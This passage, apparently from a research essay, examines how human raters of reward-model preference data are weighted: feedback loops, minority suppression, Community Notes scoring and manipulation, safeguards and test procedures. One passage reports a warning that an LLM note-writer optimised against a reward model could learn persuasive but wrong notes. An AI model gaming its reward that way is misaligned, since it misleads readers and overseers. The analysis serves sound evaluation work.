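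A developer might instead guarantee the whole minority group 20% of the influence and divide that share among its members by accuracy. But if the reference signal still comes from all users, most of the share can go to a minority rater who reports what the majority wants. Suppose users split 80/20 on every comparison, as in the first example, and 19 of the 20 minority raters report their own preference of 0.1, while one reports the majority forecast of 0.8. That one rater holds 43% of the group's influence after 100 rounds and 91% after 200.

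To protect the minority's preferences, the developer has to score minority raters against minority users. In the example, those users always choose the second response, so a report of 0.1 has a loss of only 0.01, the same as a majority rater's report scored against majority users. Careless raters in each group still receive less weight.

Weighting raters within groups requires information about users as well as raters, and somebody has to decide which groups count. Raters may misstate their membership, for instance to join a group whose choices are easy to predict, so the developer should fix each group's total share of the weight in advance. If no outcomes are available and raters are scored against others in their group, the incentive to conform that Hao and Duan proved for EM reappears inside the group, and a dissenter within the minority is no better off than before.

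Where there is no reference signal, NUTMEG replaces the single hidden correct answer of Dawid–Skene with one for each group of raters. A rater gives their group's answer with some probability, called the rater's competence, and otherwise answers from personal habit. A minority rater who contradicts the majority but agrees with other minority raters therefore keeps a high competence estimate.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data, with 150 raters split 80/20 into two groups and five ratings for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two similar methods recovered the minority's answers less often. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers. Its competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. However, the careless raters in the simulation answered at random, and Fleisig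 and colleagues' results suggest that real ones are harder to detect.

NUTMEG's main drawback is the amount of data it needs. With five random raters per item and a 20% minority, about a third of items have no minority rater, and another 41% have exactly one. One rater's answer isn't enough to tell whether the group differs from the majority or that person was careless. In the simulations, five ratings per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of raters, but a group of 10% would have needed more than 15. It would be cheaper to assign extra minority raters to contested items and then give the group its normal share when combining the answers. NUTMEG also needs each rater's group, which usually means collecting personal data. Ivey and colleagues mention grouping raters by their behavior instead but did not test it.

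The estimated answers are useful only if training can use more than one per comparison. Huang and colleagues assume a single hidden preference for each comparison, which they describe as a summary of conflicting opinions, not an objective truth. If four equally reliable raters choose the first response and one chooses the second, their method trains on the first with a multiplier of 0.64, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous vote. The dissent reduces the weight of the majority's label but never moves the model toward the minority's preference. With labels for each rater's group, a developer could train a separate reward model for each group, or train on both preferences in proportion to the groups' sizes.

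The developer can also ask raters for a preference and a separate forecast, using the questions "Which response do you prefer?" and "What percentage of users will prefer the first one?" Only the forecast affects a rater's weight. In the 80/20 example, minority raters can report a preference of 0.1 and a forecast of 0.8, and they keep their 20% of the total weight if they forecast as well as the others. The combined preference on contested comparisons stays at 0.74, and the developer gets an honest estimate of users' choices.

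Asking raters to forecast other people's preferences as well as give their own takes more of their time and doesn't penalize careless answers to the preference question. A rater could think hard about the forecast and click at random on the preference, so the developer still needs to repeat some questions. Raters who forecast well also don't necessarily have considered preferences, and if the developer uses forecast weights to average the preferences, people who understand the majority well gain influence over what the model learns about everyone's taste. It may be better to use the weights only for combining forecasts and to count preferences equally among raters who answer the repeated questions consistently. Raters who want to change the model can still exaggerate their preferences, as they can under any equal-weight average. Limiting them to a choice between the two responses would prevent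 that, but would also hide how strongly each person feels.

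## Keeping the reward model from judging the raters who trained it

Most of the remedies in the previous section depend on users' choices or extra questions to raters, which cost money and take time. A developer who has neither still has a reward model that gives a prediction for every comparison within seconds. Using it as the reference signal creates a loop:

1. Raters label a batch, and the developer trains the reward model on their combined preferences.
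2. The system scores each rater against the model's predictions.
3. Raters who agree with the model gain share, and the others lose it.
4. The developer retrains the model on labels combined with the new shares, which moves it closer to the raters who already agreed with it.

Scoring raters by how often they agree with the reward model requires no experts, no waiting and no second rater per comparison. It also catches very careless raters, since someone who clicks at random will disagree with the model even where the answer is obvious. But it penalizes raters with less common views too, and giving their ratings less weight reduces the influence of those views on the next model.

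Many developers enter the loop without meaning to, because they use the reward model to clean labels and don't think of this as scoring people. In *Preference VLM* (2025), an AI system that reads images supplies most of the labels, and people label the uncertain cases. While the reward model is still training, the method treats labels close to its predictions as clean and labels far from them as probably wrong. The justification is that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label that contradicts the network early on is suspect. That reasoning suits random mistakes, but a habit that most raters share is itself a general pattern, so the filter flags the raters who lack it, as Luo and colleagues' method does.

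### Two camps and one reward model

A small calculation shows how fast the loop can run. Suppose raters form two camps that disagree on every comparison. Camp A always reports 1, camp B always reports 0, and A's share of the total weight is s. A reward model fitted to the combined preference predicts s, so the squared losses are

A's loss = (1 − s)², B's loss = s²

With the linear update and α = 0.25, camp A, which starts with 55% of the total weight, has a loss of 0.2025, and camp B has a loss of 0.3025. A keeps 94.9% of its weight and B keeps 92.4%, so A's share rises to 55.7%. The retrained model then predicts 0.557, which lowers A's loss and raises B's, so A's share rises slightly more in the next round. It passes 85% after 18 rounds and reaches 90% after 20.

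The average loss, weighted by share, falls from 0.25 to 0.09, which the developer would see as progress. It falls because the raters who disagree with the model no longer count for much, and it would fall by the same amount whether or not A is right.

When A's share is exactly 50%, both camps have a loss of 0.25 and the shares don't change, but this balance is unstable because any gap between A's share and 50% grows by about 13% a round. A panel of 20 raters drawn at random from an evenly divided population has an uneven split 82% of the time, so chance in recruitment is enough to start the drift. A developer can rerun expectation–maximization from another starting point, but here each round's model supplies the next round's scores, and by round 20 the raters who would have moved the model in the other direction have a tenth of the weight.

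Independent checks can turn the drift around. Suppose the disputed questions are factual and B is right. An expert answers a random fraction c of them, and on those comparisons the system uses the expert's answer in place of the model's prediction. The losses become

A's loss = (1 − c) × (1 − s)² + c, B's loss = (1 − c) × s²

The two are equal when s = 1 / (2(1 − c)). Below that share A declines, and above it A still takes over.

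| Rounds completed | A's share, no checks | A's share, 10% checked | A's share, 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 59% | 55% | 50% |
| 10 | 67% | 54% | 42% |
| 15 | 78% | 53% | 29% |
| 20 | 90% | 50% | 15% |

Checking 10% of the comparisons raises the tipping point from 50% to 55.6%, which is barely enough in this example, and checking 20% raises it to 62.5%. If A had started with 70%, checking 20% would not have been enough. The correct camp wins from any starting share only when the developer checks at least half of the disputed comparisons. The developer needs far fewer checks if only the checked comparisons change the weights and the model's predictions are ignored when scoring raters. The correct camp then gains weight however small it is, but each rater's score is noisier because it depends on fewer comparisons.

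Checks help less on questions of taste. If users split evenly and each check is one random user's choice, the checks add the same loss to both camps, and 50% remains an unstable equilibrium. If users lean toward one camp, enough checks bring back the drift toward the majority described in the previous section.

### Filtering labels with reward models

Filtering out labels can have the same effect in one pass as the weights have in 18 rounds. Suppose the camps disagree on a fifth of all comparisons, B's labels on those comparisons are 9% of the dataset, and careless errors on the other comparisons are another 3%. A developer trains a reward model on everything and removes the 10% of labels that it contradicts most. This removes the careless errors first, because the model is confident about those comparisons, and the rest of the removed labels are B's. A's side then has 85% of the remaining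 labels on the disputed comparisons, up from 55%. Removing 12% would leave only A's labels on those comparisons.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a benchmark of 13 ways to clean preference data, tested a filter of this kind and a version that uses outside models. For the internal filter, Yeh and Li trained eight reward models on the dataset itself, averaged each label's score gap across them, and removed or reversed the labels with the smallest average gaps. The eight models differed only in their random seeds, so they shared any biases in the dataset. The outside version counted a label as wrong when more than half of six publicly available reward models scored the rejected response higher. Yeh and Li then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only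 within a column.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Internal models, labels removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Internal models, labels reversed | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Outside vote, labels removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Outside vote, labels reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

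Removing labels by outside vote beat no cleaning on all four datasets. The internal filter gave small gains on three and a loss on the fourth, even though Yeh and Li tried four removal rates and reported the best result. Reversing labels was usually worse than removing them, and reversing them by outside vote halved the score on the safety dataset. This fits the two-camp picture, in which removing a label drops a dissenter's vote and reversing it also adds a vote for the other side.

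The benchmark is weaker evidence that outside models clean labels *correctly*. It measures success with another reward model, which may share preferences with the six that voted. Yeh and Li also counted how often GPT-4o judged the cleaned model's response at least as good as the uncleaned one's. The outside vote with removal reached 65% to 77%, but this rate counts ties as successes, so it can exceed 50% without any improvement. None of these figures show whose labels the filters removed.

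### Community Notes

The best-documented feedback loop between raters and the system that scores them is outside language-model training, in Community Notes on X (formerly Birdwatch on Twitter). Users attach short notes to misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm uses these ratings to assign each note a status, and contributors earn standing when their ratings match the note's eventual status.

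Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the original algorithm. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as

overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's position × note's position)

The algorithm learns the positions, which are numbers on one axis, from the ratings alone. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls the two sides camps, because the product of a rater's position and a note's position is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are not. Suppose raters at +1 all rate a note 1, raters at −1 all rate it 0, and the overall average is 0.5. A note position of 0.5 explains every rating exactly, and the note's score is zero. If both camps rate the note 1, position explains nothing and the score rises toward 0.5. Penalties pull all these numbers toward zero, and the penalty on the score is five times the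 penalty on positions, so the score reflects only what the positions can't explain. The algorithm labels a note "helpful" at a score of 0.40.

After a first fit, the algorithm gives notes provisional statuses and computes each rater's helpfulness, which is the proportion of ratings that match. It drops raters below 66%, along with authors of poorly rated notes, and fits the model again without them. X's documentation, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, gives a later version of the formula:

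(matching ratings − 10 × notes rated helpful that were extremely abusive) / all valid ratings

A rater with 36 matches in 40 valid ratings scores 90%, but approving one abusive note lowers the score to 65% and excludes the rater.

Several features of this design limit the loop. A note that only one camp likes gets no clear status however large that camp is, whereas in the two-camp model a lead of 55% to 45% was enough to move the target. Ratings of notes without a clear status don't count toward helpfulness, so raters face no direct penalty on most of the questions that divide them. A rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a status, so raters can't copy it. The filter is a threshold that gives equal influence to all raters who pass, so a long record of agreement can't compound into a dominant share. In the original algorithm,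 every run begins with all raters who have enough ratings, so exclusions don't carry over between runs.

The filter is still crude. In the pilot, the filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings, whereas the filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested worked best when they removed only 2% to 4% of raters. A rater can qualify with a single valid rating, so passing depends a lot on luck. A rater who matches 80% of the time has an 80% chance of passing after one valid rating, 64% after two and 90% after three. By 2025 X no longer used the filter everywhere. According to Community Notes (2025), the separate models for particular topics work best without it, because it tends to remove too many ratings.

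Contributors may also change their behavior to keep their standing. In 2022 Twitter introduced Rating Impact, a score that starts at zero and must reach five before a new contributor can write notes. The score rises when a rating matches the note's final status and falls when it doesn't. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, reran the published algorithm on the public data from before and after the change. The proportion of raters on the minority side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 contributors active in both periods, the correlation between a rating and the product of the rater's and the note's positions on the axis fell from 0.79 to 0.53, so their camp predicted their ratings less well. The share of minority contributors' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the share for other contributors.

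Conformity would produce these patterns, but the timing is poor evidence of cause. Twitter made notes visible to more people in the same announcement, and it relaxed the definition of "helpful" around the same time. New contributors could explain much of the shift in camp sizes. They can't explain the correlation, which was measured in a fixed group of 1,202 people, although the notes that group rated may have changed. Alimohammadi and colleagues call their comparison of controversial and other topics descriptive. They also found that the algorithm's error in predicting the following week's ratings rose by 76%, which could come from strategic rating or from a more varied group of raters.

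In the model, a conforming contributor's rating is a weighted average of their own view and the status they expect the note to receive, with less weight on their own view when the topic is more controversial. Someone whose own view is 0.2 and who expects a consensus of 0.8 reports 0.32 if the weight on their own view is 0.8, and 0.62 if it is 0.3. When everyone reports their own view, the algorithm recovers the notes' true scores as the numbers of raters and notes grow, but conformity biases its estimates, most strongly on controversial notes.

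### Scoring raters by their fit to a model

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by predictability instead of agreement. The system fits the Community Notes model, measures the gap between each rating and its prediction, and weights each rater by one divided by their average squared gap. A dissenter whose ratings the model predicts well therefore keeps a high weight. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this weighting lowered the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the mean error by 6%.

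Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, reject weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are. A partisan who approves every note from one side and rejects every note from the other is perfectly predictable, and so would become one of the most trusted raters. They instead give each rater a *quality sensitivity*, a number that multiplies the note's score in the prediction. It is high if knowing a note's quality helps to predict the rater's ratings after accounting for leniency and position. The partisan's sensitivity is near zero. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy on high-traffic notes.

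Goyal and colleagues seem right on this point, because a predictable rater need not be an informative one. But both methods are still partly circular. In the predictability method, Alimohammadi and colleagues calculate the gaps using a model fit to the same ratings, including the rater's own. The model has two parameters for each rater, so without the penalties it could fit someone with only two ratings nearly perfectly. In the other method, the raters with high sensitivity largely determine the notes' scores, and those scores determine who has high sensitivity. Removing the left–right axis takes out one shared bias, but if most raters on both sides prefer longer notes, the algorithm will still treat length as quality and give more weight to the raters who like it most. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for note quality, and their tests on real data use internal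 consistency. In simulations, where they knew which raters were good, the sensitivity ranked a good rater above a bad one more than 94% of the time.

People can also move the target deliberately. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that bad raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted while making up only 5% to 20% of raters. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that gained "helpful" status about three hours after its author proposed it. A Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked its followers to rate it unhelpful, and a day later the note had lost that status. This doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but under X's published rules, early raters who had marked the note helpful would no longer get credit for it, so such a campaign affects raters' scores as well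 as the note.

### When the deployed model shapes the outcomes

Scoring raters against outcomes observed after deployment avoids judging them by the model they trained, but the model may have influenced those outcomes. Suppose 60% of users prefer concise answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. The developer trains the model to give concise answers, and each month 10% of the remaining users who prefer detail leave. After 10 months, 81% of remaining users prefer concise answers, and after 20 months more than 92% do, although nobody has changed their mind. Raters who predict that users will prefer concise answers look more accurate every month.

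The model also writes the responses that people compare. Once it has learned to be concise, both responses in most pairs will be concise, so raters and users can't show that they would have preferred something else. Users may also come to expect whatever style they see most often.

Li, De and colleagues (2025) discuss this risk in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, which proposes letting language models write notes while people go on rating them. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would rate a draft, calculate the draft's resulting score, and train the writer on that score. They warn that the writer could converge on a bland, inoffensive style, or become good at writing persuasive notes that are wrong. If this were combined with Rating Impact, a rater who spotted the error in a persuasive note would contradict the note's eventual status and lose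 standing. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, also rewarding drafts that are new in style or framing, which would keep some variety in what people rate.

### Safeguards

Each safeguard deals with a different source of circularity.

| Safeguard | A rater's own labels in the target | A habit that most raters share | Outcomes shaped by the deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the rater's labels | Removes it | No effect | No effect |
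| Held-out gold questions | Removes it | Removes it unless the experts share the habit | Removes it |
| Random audits | Removes it | Removes it unless the auditors share the habit | Removes it, except for responses the model no longer writes |
| Outside outcomes | Removes most of it | Removes it unless users share the habit | No effect without a comparison group |
| Cap on weight changes | Slows it | Slows it | Slows it |

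Raters get lower losses when the model that scores them was trained on their own labels. If a rater with share s reports r and the others' weighted average is m, the combined preference is s × r + (1 − s) × m, and the rater's measured loss is (1 − s)² × (r − m)². A rater with half the total weight gets only a quarter of the loss they would get if scored against the others' average alone. For example, if they report 1 and the others average 0.35, their loss is 0.11 instead of 0.42. This makes it hardest to reduce the weight of the most trusted raters. Training the scoring model without the rater's labels removes this advantage. Ten models, each leaving out a different tenth of the raters, are enough, so a developer doesn't need to train one per rater.

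Leaving one rater out does almost nothing about a shared bias. Suppose 100 equally weighted raters split 55 to 45 between A and B. When a rater who prefers A is left out, the model's predicted probability for A is 54/99. When a rater who prefers B is left out, it is 55/99. Their squared losses are 0.207 and 0.309, compared with 0.2025 and 0.3025 when everyone is included, so the gap between the camps widens slightly. Leaving out the rater's whole camp would give both camps a loss of 1, but someone who clicked at random would score better than either.

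The developer should keep the gold questions used to score raters out of the reward model's training data, so that the model can be tested on them too. If it misses the questions on which the longer response is plainly worse, the developer knows that raters have taught it to prefer longer responses, and that scores based on the model will penalize raters who don't share that preference.

Experts should audit comparisons at random, because this can find mistakes that the model has learned from the raters. Experts often look first at labels the model contradicts, since most errors seem to be there. But if every rater makes the same mistake on 5% of comparisons, the model learns the mistake and contradicts none of those labels, so this kind of audit would never find it. A random audit of 100 comparisons would find five of these mistakes on average, and at least one 99% of the time. If only audited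 comparisons change the weights, and raters can't tell in advance which ones will be checked, a rater's average audited loss is an unbiased estimate of their loss on all comparisons. With 20 audits a week, its standard error can be as high as 0.11, so the weights should change slowly.

A developer could wait to score raters until it has outside evidence, such as comparisons of responses by a random sample of users. Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes their algorithm chose in a similar way, though they didn't test the raters. They surveyed random samples of Twitter users, excluded Birdwatch contributors, and showed the notes to only some respondents. Those who saw the notes were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. To reduce the deployed model's influence on the answers, the developer can keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on an earlier model, include some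 responses in styles that the current model has dropped, and survey people who have left.

The developer can limit how much the weights change per step or in total. A smaller step only slows the loop. At α = 0.053, camp A's share still goes from 55% to 85%, but in about 85 rounds instead of the 18 it takes at α = 0.25. The delay is useful only if better evidence arrives in the meantime. If outcomes take four weeks and the weights change weekly, A's share will have risen to 58.2% at α = 0.25 before the developer can correct it, compared with 55.6% at α = 0.053. A limit on the total change gives lasting protection. If the developer divides half of the influence equally among raters, as suggested for dissenters, the model's prediction can never rise above 77.5%, even if camp A gets all the remaining weight.

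## Testing a weighting scheme before relying on it

Regret bounds and proofs of truthfulness apply to raters who behave as the model assumes. A developer also needs to know how well a scheme works with real raters, some of whom answer carelessly, exaggerate or dissent. The main experiments on the linear update are Hao and Duan's own, and they leave most of this untested.

### Simulated raters

Hao and Duan's 2024 simulation drew preferences (from 0 to 1) and p at random. With five raters, 100 rounds and 50 comparisons per round, the more accurate raters ended up with higher weights. With 100 raters, the average regret of the linear update fell toward zero as the number of rounds grew, while the average regret of plain averaging and of the median did not.

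If the simulated preferences were independent of p, every rater would have the same expected loss, 1/3, and none would stay more accurate than the others. The average of 100 such raters would be close to 0.5 and have a loss of about 0.25. After a few rounds it would beat the best single rater, and its regret would be negative. But Hao and Duan report positive regret for averaging throughout, so the preferences must have depended on p in some way they don't describe. They also report only weights and regret, so the simulation does not show whether the summaries improved.

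In Hao and Duan's fuller description of the 2026 simulation, five raters each report on 20 comparisons per round for 500 rounds. Each report differs from the truth by a random distance within that rater's band. The losses and shares below follow from the update rule if these distances are spread evenly within each band.

| Rater | Distance from the truth | Average loss | Share after 100 rounds | Share after 500 rounds |
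|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.003 | 66% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.25 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.36 | 10% | Almost 0% |
| 4 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.49 | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 5 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.64 | 2% | Almost 0% |

This agrees with the published result, in which the best rater's share rises above 0.9. But the task is very easy, because rater 1 never loses more than 0.01 on a comparison and the others always lose at least 0.20. A developer who followed the rater with the best record would choose rater 1 after a single comparison. The linear update takes about 190 rounds to give rater 1 a 90% share, or more than three and a half years of weekly updates.

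The panel also puts the other schemes at a disadvantage. Raters 3, 4 and 5 lean toward the wrong response on every comparison, so the plain average does too. Expectation–maximization, which does not use p, would learn the wrong answers from this majority. Its failure would show that a reference signal is useful, but would reveal little about which update rule uses it best.

Hao and Duan also ran panels of 5 to 25 raters. Regret fell with more rounds, but it fell more slowly in larger panels. In the 50-rater comparison mentioned earlier, regret did not fall under expectation–maximization, the median or the exponential update.

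The result for the exponential update is hard to explain. The update rewards small exaggerations, but the earlier calculation ruled them out as the cause. Hao and Duan do not prove that the update's regret is linear or say how they simulated the misreports. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to doubt the result. As mentioned earlier, it covers forecasters who want the system to choose them. Under certain conditions on the algorithm, regret against the best forecaster's beliefs grows only like √T, provided that forecasters avoid any report that would serve them worse than another whatever the others did.

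The earlier regret bound for the exponential update, ln N / η, narrows down the explanation. It holds for any η up to 0.5 and compares the system with the best rater's *reports*. At this simulation's step size, the bound grows like √T, so its average per round shrinks. Average regret against *beliefs* can stay flat only if even the most accurate rater keeps submitting reports much worse than their beliefs. Exaggeration would not do this to a rater like rater 1, whose beliefs always lean the right way, because a more extreme report would be closer to the truth. If the 50 raters resembled the five in the table, they must have misreported in ways that reduce their weight under the exponential update.

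### Fine-tuning on radio data

Hao and Duan's language model test used the WiFi recordings mentioned earlier, which cover four channels. The raters were radio receivers with different noise levels and biases, and each reported a probability that a channel was busy. Each of the 20 rounds used 20,000 items for training and the next 5,000 in time for testing. After each scheme combined the reports, Hao and Duan trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with DPO. The model only had to choose between "busy" and "idle", and its answer was the word it gave the higher probability.

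The linear update was tested against expectation–maximization, the exponential update, the median, Liu and Etesami's weighted voting and a Bayesian estimate of each rater's accuracy. EXP3 replaced the exponential update in tests of the linear rule for one rater per round. The linear schemes had the highest win rate in both settings and for all four sizes of GPT-2, and the median came second.

The design's strengths are that the recordings show which channels were actually busy and that the test items always come later than the training items. But radios do not misreport to gain influence, so the experiment adds simulated misreports, which the paper does not describe. Because the linear update is truthful in theory, its simulated raters report honestly, while those under rival schemes do not. The experiment therefore assumes the difference in behavior that a test with people would have to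 demonstrate. A fairer comparison would run every scheme on both the honest and the distorted reports.

The measure of success is also misleading. Hao and Duan define the win rate as the share of test items that the trained model gets right and the original GPT-2 gets wrong, so items that training made worse do not lower it. Suppose the original model is right on 3,000 of 5,000 items. A model that reversed all of the original's answers would be right on only 2,000, yet have a win rate of 40%. A model that was right on 4,500, including 1,800 of the 2,000 that the original missed, would have a win rate of 36%. The win rate also cannot exceed the original model's error rate, which helps explain why it fell slightly for larger versions of GPT-2. Accuracy on the same items would avoid both problems.

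### People who know they are being scored

There seems to be no published trial that weighted people's preference labels by accuracy, told them so, and compared them with similar people whose labels were weighted equally. The changes on Community Notes after Twitter introduced Rating Impact are the closest evidence from a working system, but several other things changed at the same time.

Some people distort their reports to win forecasting contests. Frongillo and colleagues mention the winner of a 2017 basketball contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, who admitted to skewing predictions. Rewarding only the top score creates this incentive. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5, and Alice forecasts 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not, so Alice, the best forecaster, never wins. A developer who keeps only the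 top rater, or pays a bonus only to that rater, creates the same incentive whatever update rule sets the weights.

*Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017) describes a laboratory game that comes closer to weighting. Two advisers competed for a client who was looking for a coin in one of two urns. On each trial, the client chose an adviser to follow. Both advisers then saw, for half a second, a grid of black and white squares that showed the probability that the coin was in the black urn, and gave advice on a ten-level scale of confidence. Each participant played one adviser, and a computer played the other adviser and the client.

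Participants claimed more confidence than the grid justified. They overclaimed more when the client was ignoring them, and most when their recent advice had been better than the rival's but the client still preferred the rival. The result held in a version where people played all three roles. The average effect of being ignored was small, and about a third of the participants showed the opposite pattern. The client also saw how confident each adviser was, whereas a weighting system can simply score the reports. Still, Hertz and colleagues' results are a reason to watch raters whose weight has just dropped, especially those who think the drop unfair.

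### A test procedure

A developer can do most of the testing with simulated raters based on real ones. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) describes an early example, which used measured error rates for groups of crowdworkers on groups of tasks to simulate 100 workers who each answered 100,000 two-choice questions. Even fixed weights of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 for three grades of worker gave better results than equal weights.

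For preference labels, the test could go as follows.

1. Collect a pilot batch with equal weights, including some repeated comparisons and a reference signal, and estimate how accurate and consistent the raters are.
2. Simulate honest, careless, exaggerating and dissenting raters, in several proportions.
3. Run every scheme on the same reports, with equal weights and Dawid–Skene among them. Then let each simulated rater submit whatever pays best under each scheme, and run them again.
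4. Measure the loss on comparisons that played no part in setting the weights, separately for each group of users.
5. Calculate how many raters the result really depends on, and repeat the test without the most influential ones.
6. Try the scheme on real raters before the weights affect any training.

If raters may plan several rounds ahead, step 3 should include a scheme designed for them. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) presents schemes that are exactly truthful for such raters and have vanishing average regret. Freeman and colleagues had left open whether such schemes existed.

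An invented example shows why the results need to be split by group. Twenty raters compare pairs of responses, and the first response is always the one most users prefer. On 80% of comparisons, 90% of all users prefer it. The other 20% are contested, with users split 80% to 20%. Twelve honest raters always report 0.9. Two exaggerators share their views but report 1. Three careless raters report 0.1 or 0.9 at random. Three dissenters report 0.9 on the agreed comparisons and 0.1 on the contested ones. The reference signal is one random user's choice, the batches are large, and α is 0.053. The table gives the expected squared loss of each scheme's combined preference.

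| Scheme | All comparisons | Agreed | Contested, majority users | Contested, minority users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.074 | 0.534 |
| Linear update, 100 rounds | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.654 |
| Linear update, 500 rounds | 0.106 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.804 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.120 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The linear update cuts the careless raters' combined share from 15% to under 4% in 100 rounds, as intended. But its overall loss is only slightly lower than that of equal weights, and the loss for minority users rises by half in 500 rounds. Dawid–Skene does worst overall because it treats a 90% preference as a certainty, and it ignores the minority users completely.

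The weighting scheme barely detects the exaggerators. Reporting 1 instead of 0.9 adds so little loss that their combined share of the weight rises from 10% to 11% after 100 rounds, as the careless raters lose theirs. A calibration check finds them more easily. The developer takes all the comparisons on which a rater reported 1 and counts how often users chose the other response. Here they did so 12% of the time, whereas they never would if the reports were calibrated.

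The test also needs enough data to tell raters apart. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if everyone reports honestly, choosing the rater with the best total score gives someone within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

2 × ln(N/δ) / ε²

comparisons with independent outcomes. For 20 raters and 95% confidence, that is about 1,200 comparisons at ε = 0.1 and 4,800 at ε = 0.05. Differences between trained models can be smaller still. Huang and colleagues' reliability method usually gained one or two percentage points over an unweighted vote, and a win rate near 50% has a standard error of one point even with 2,500 test prompts.

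### The effective number of raters

A panel of 20 people may in practice be a panel of two. The *effective number of raters* measures this:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

The effective number of raters is one divided by the sum of their squared shares of the total weight. With equal shares, it equals the number of raters. If one of five raters has a share of 0.9 and the other four have 0.025 each, the squares add up to 0.81 + 4 × 0.000625 = 0.8125, so the effective number is about 1.2. If the raters' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.2, the error of the equal-weight average has a standard deviation of 0.09. With the unequal shares it is 0.18, close to the 0.2 for a single rater.

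A low effective number of raters can be appropriate. In Hao and Duan's panel, relying on rater 1 alone is correct, because the other four add only errors. But if the raters were about equally good, an effective number of 1.2 would mean that the update had given one rater most of the weight by chance.

A high effective number of raters does not guarantee that every group keeps its influence, because the formula uses only individual raters' shares of the total weight. In the 20-rater panel, the effective number is still 14.3 after 500 rounds, although the three dissenters' combined share has dropped to 1.7%. The developer should therefore also track each group's total share. Raters who copy one another or follow the same habit also inflate the number. If three of five equally weighted raters always choose the longer response, the formula gives 5, but counting the three as one rater with a share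 of 0.6 gives 2.3.

Removing raters shows how much they influence the labels. Suppose the rater with a 0.9 share of the weight reports 0.9 on a comparison and the other four report 0.3. The combined preference is 0.84, but without the top rater it is 0.3, so that rater alone decides the winner. The developer can repeat this for each influential rater, count how many labels change sides, and have experts review a sample of those labels. Removing whole groups is also useful, because removing one of three raters with the same habit changes little.

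### A trial with real raters

Simulations cannot show how raters will react to being weighted. To test this, the developer can randomly assign raters to two groups and score both in the same way, telling one group that accuracy will set their weights and giving the other equal weights.

The trial should compare raters' reports as well as their losses. Suppose each arm has 50 raters, and those in the weighted arm exaggerate by 0.05. If their beliefs are well calibrated, this raises their average loss by only 0.0025. If raters' average losses have a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between the arms has a standard error of 0.01, so the trial would miss the effect. But the average distance of the reports from 0.5 would rise by 0.05. If that distance has a standard deviation of 0.1 between raters, the difference between the arms has a standard error of 0.02, and the trial would probably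 detect the exaggeration.

The weighted arm can include some comparisons that raters know are unscored. A rater who gives moderate reports on those and extreme ones on the rest is responding to the scoring. Some raters should also see their weight fall during the trial, to test whether they then overclaim more, as advisers in the urn game did when they were ignored.

### Warning signs in operation

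The developer should keep calculating the same measures once the scheme is running. Most warning signs have more than one possible cause, so the developer should check what caused each one before changing the weights.

| Warning sign | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's share passes one half | The rater is much better, or shares a bias with the reference signal | Labels without that rater, and the rater's answers to gold questions |
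| Loss falls on scored comparisons but not on held-out ones | Circular scoring | Scores against a signal the raters did not influence |
| Low weights cluster in one group or topic | Honest dissent | Repeated comparisons and agreement within the group |
| Reports move toward 0 and 1 | Exaggeration | How often outcomes contradict near-certain reports |
| Raters disagree less than in the pilot | Conformity, or forecasts in place of preferences | Reports on unscored comparisons |
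| A trusted rater gets worse on one subject | Fatigue, new material, or deliberate use of influence | An expert audit of that subject |
| Raters skip difficult comparisons | Skipping costs less than answering | The loss assigned to a skipped comparison |
| Weights hardly move | The step size is too small, or the raters are equally accurate | A simulation with one rater known to be better |
| Equal weights do as well on held-out comparisons | The weights add nothing | Whether to stop weighting |

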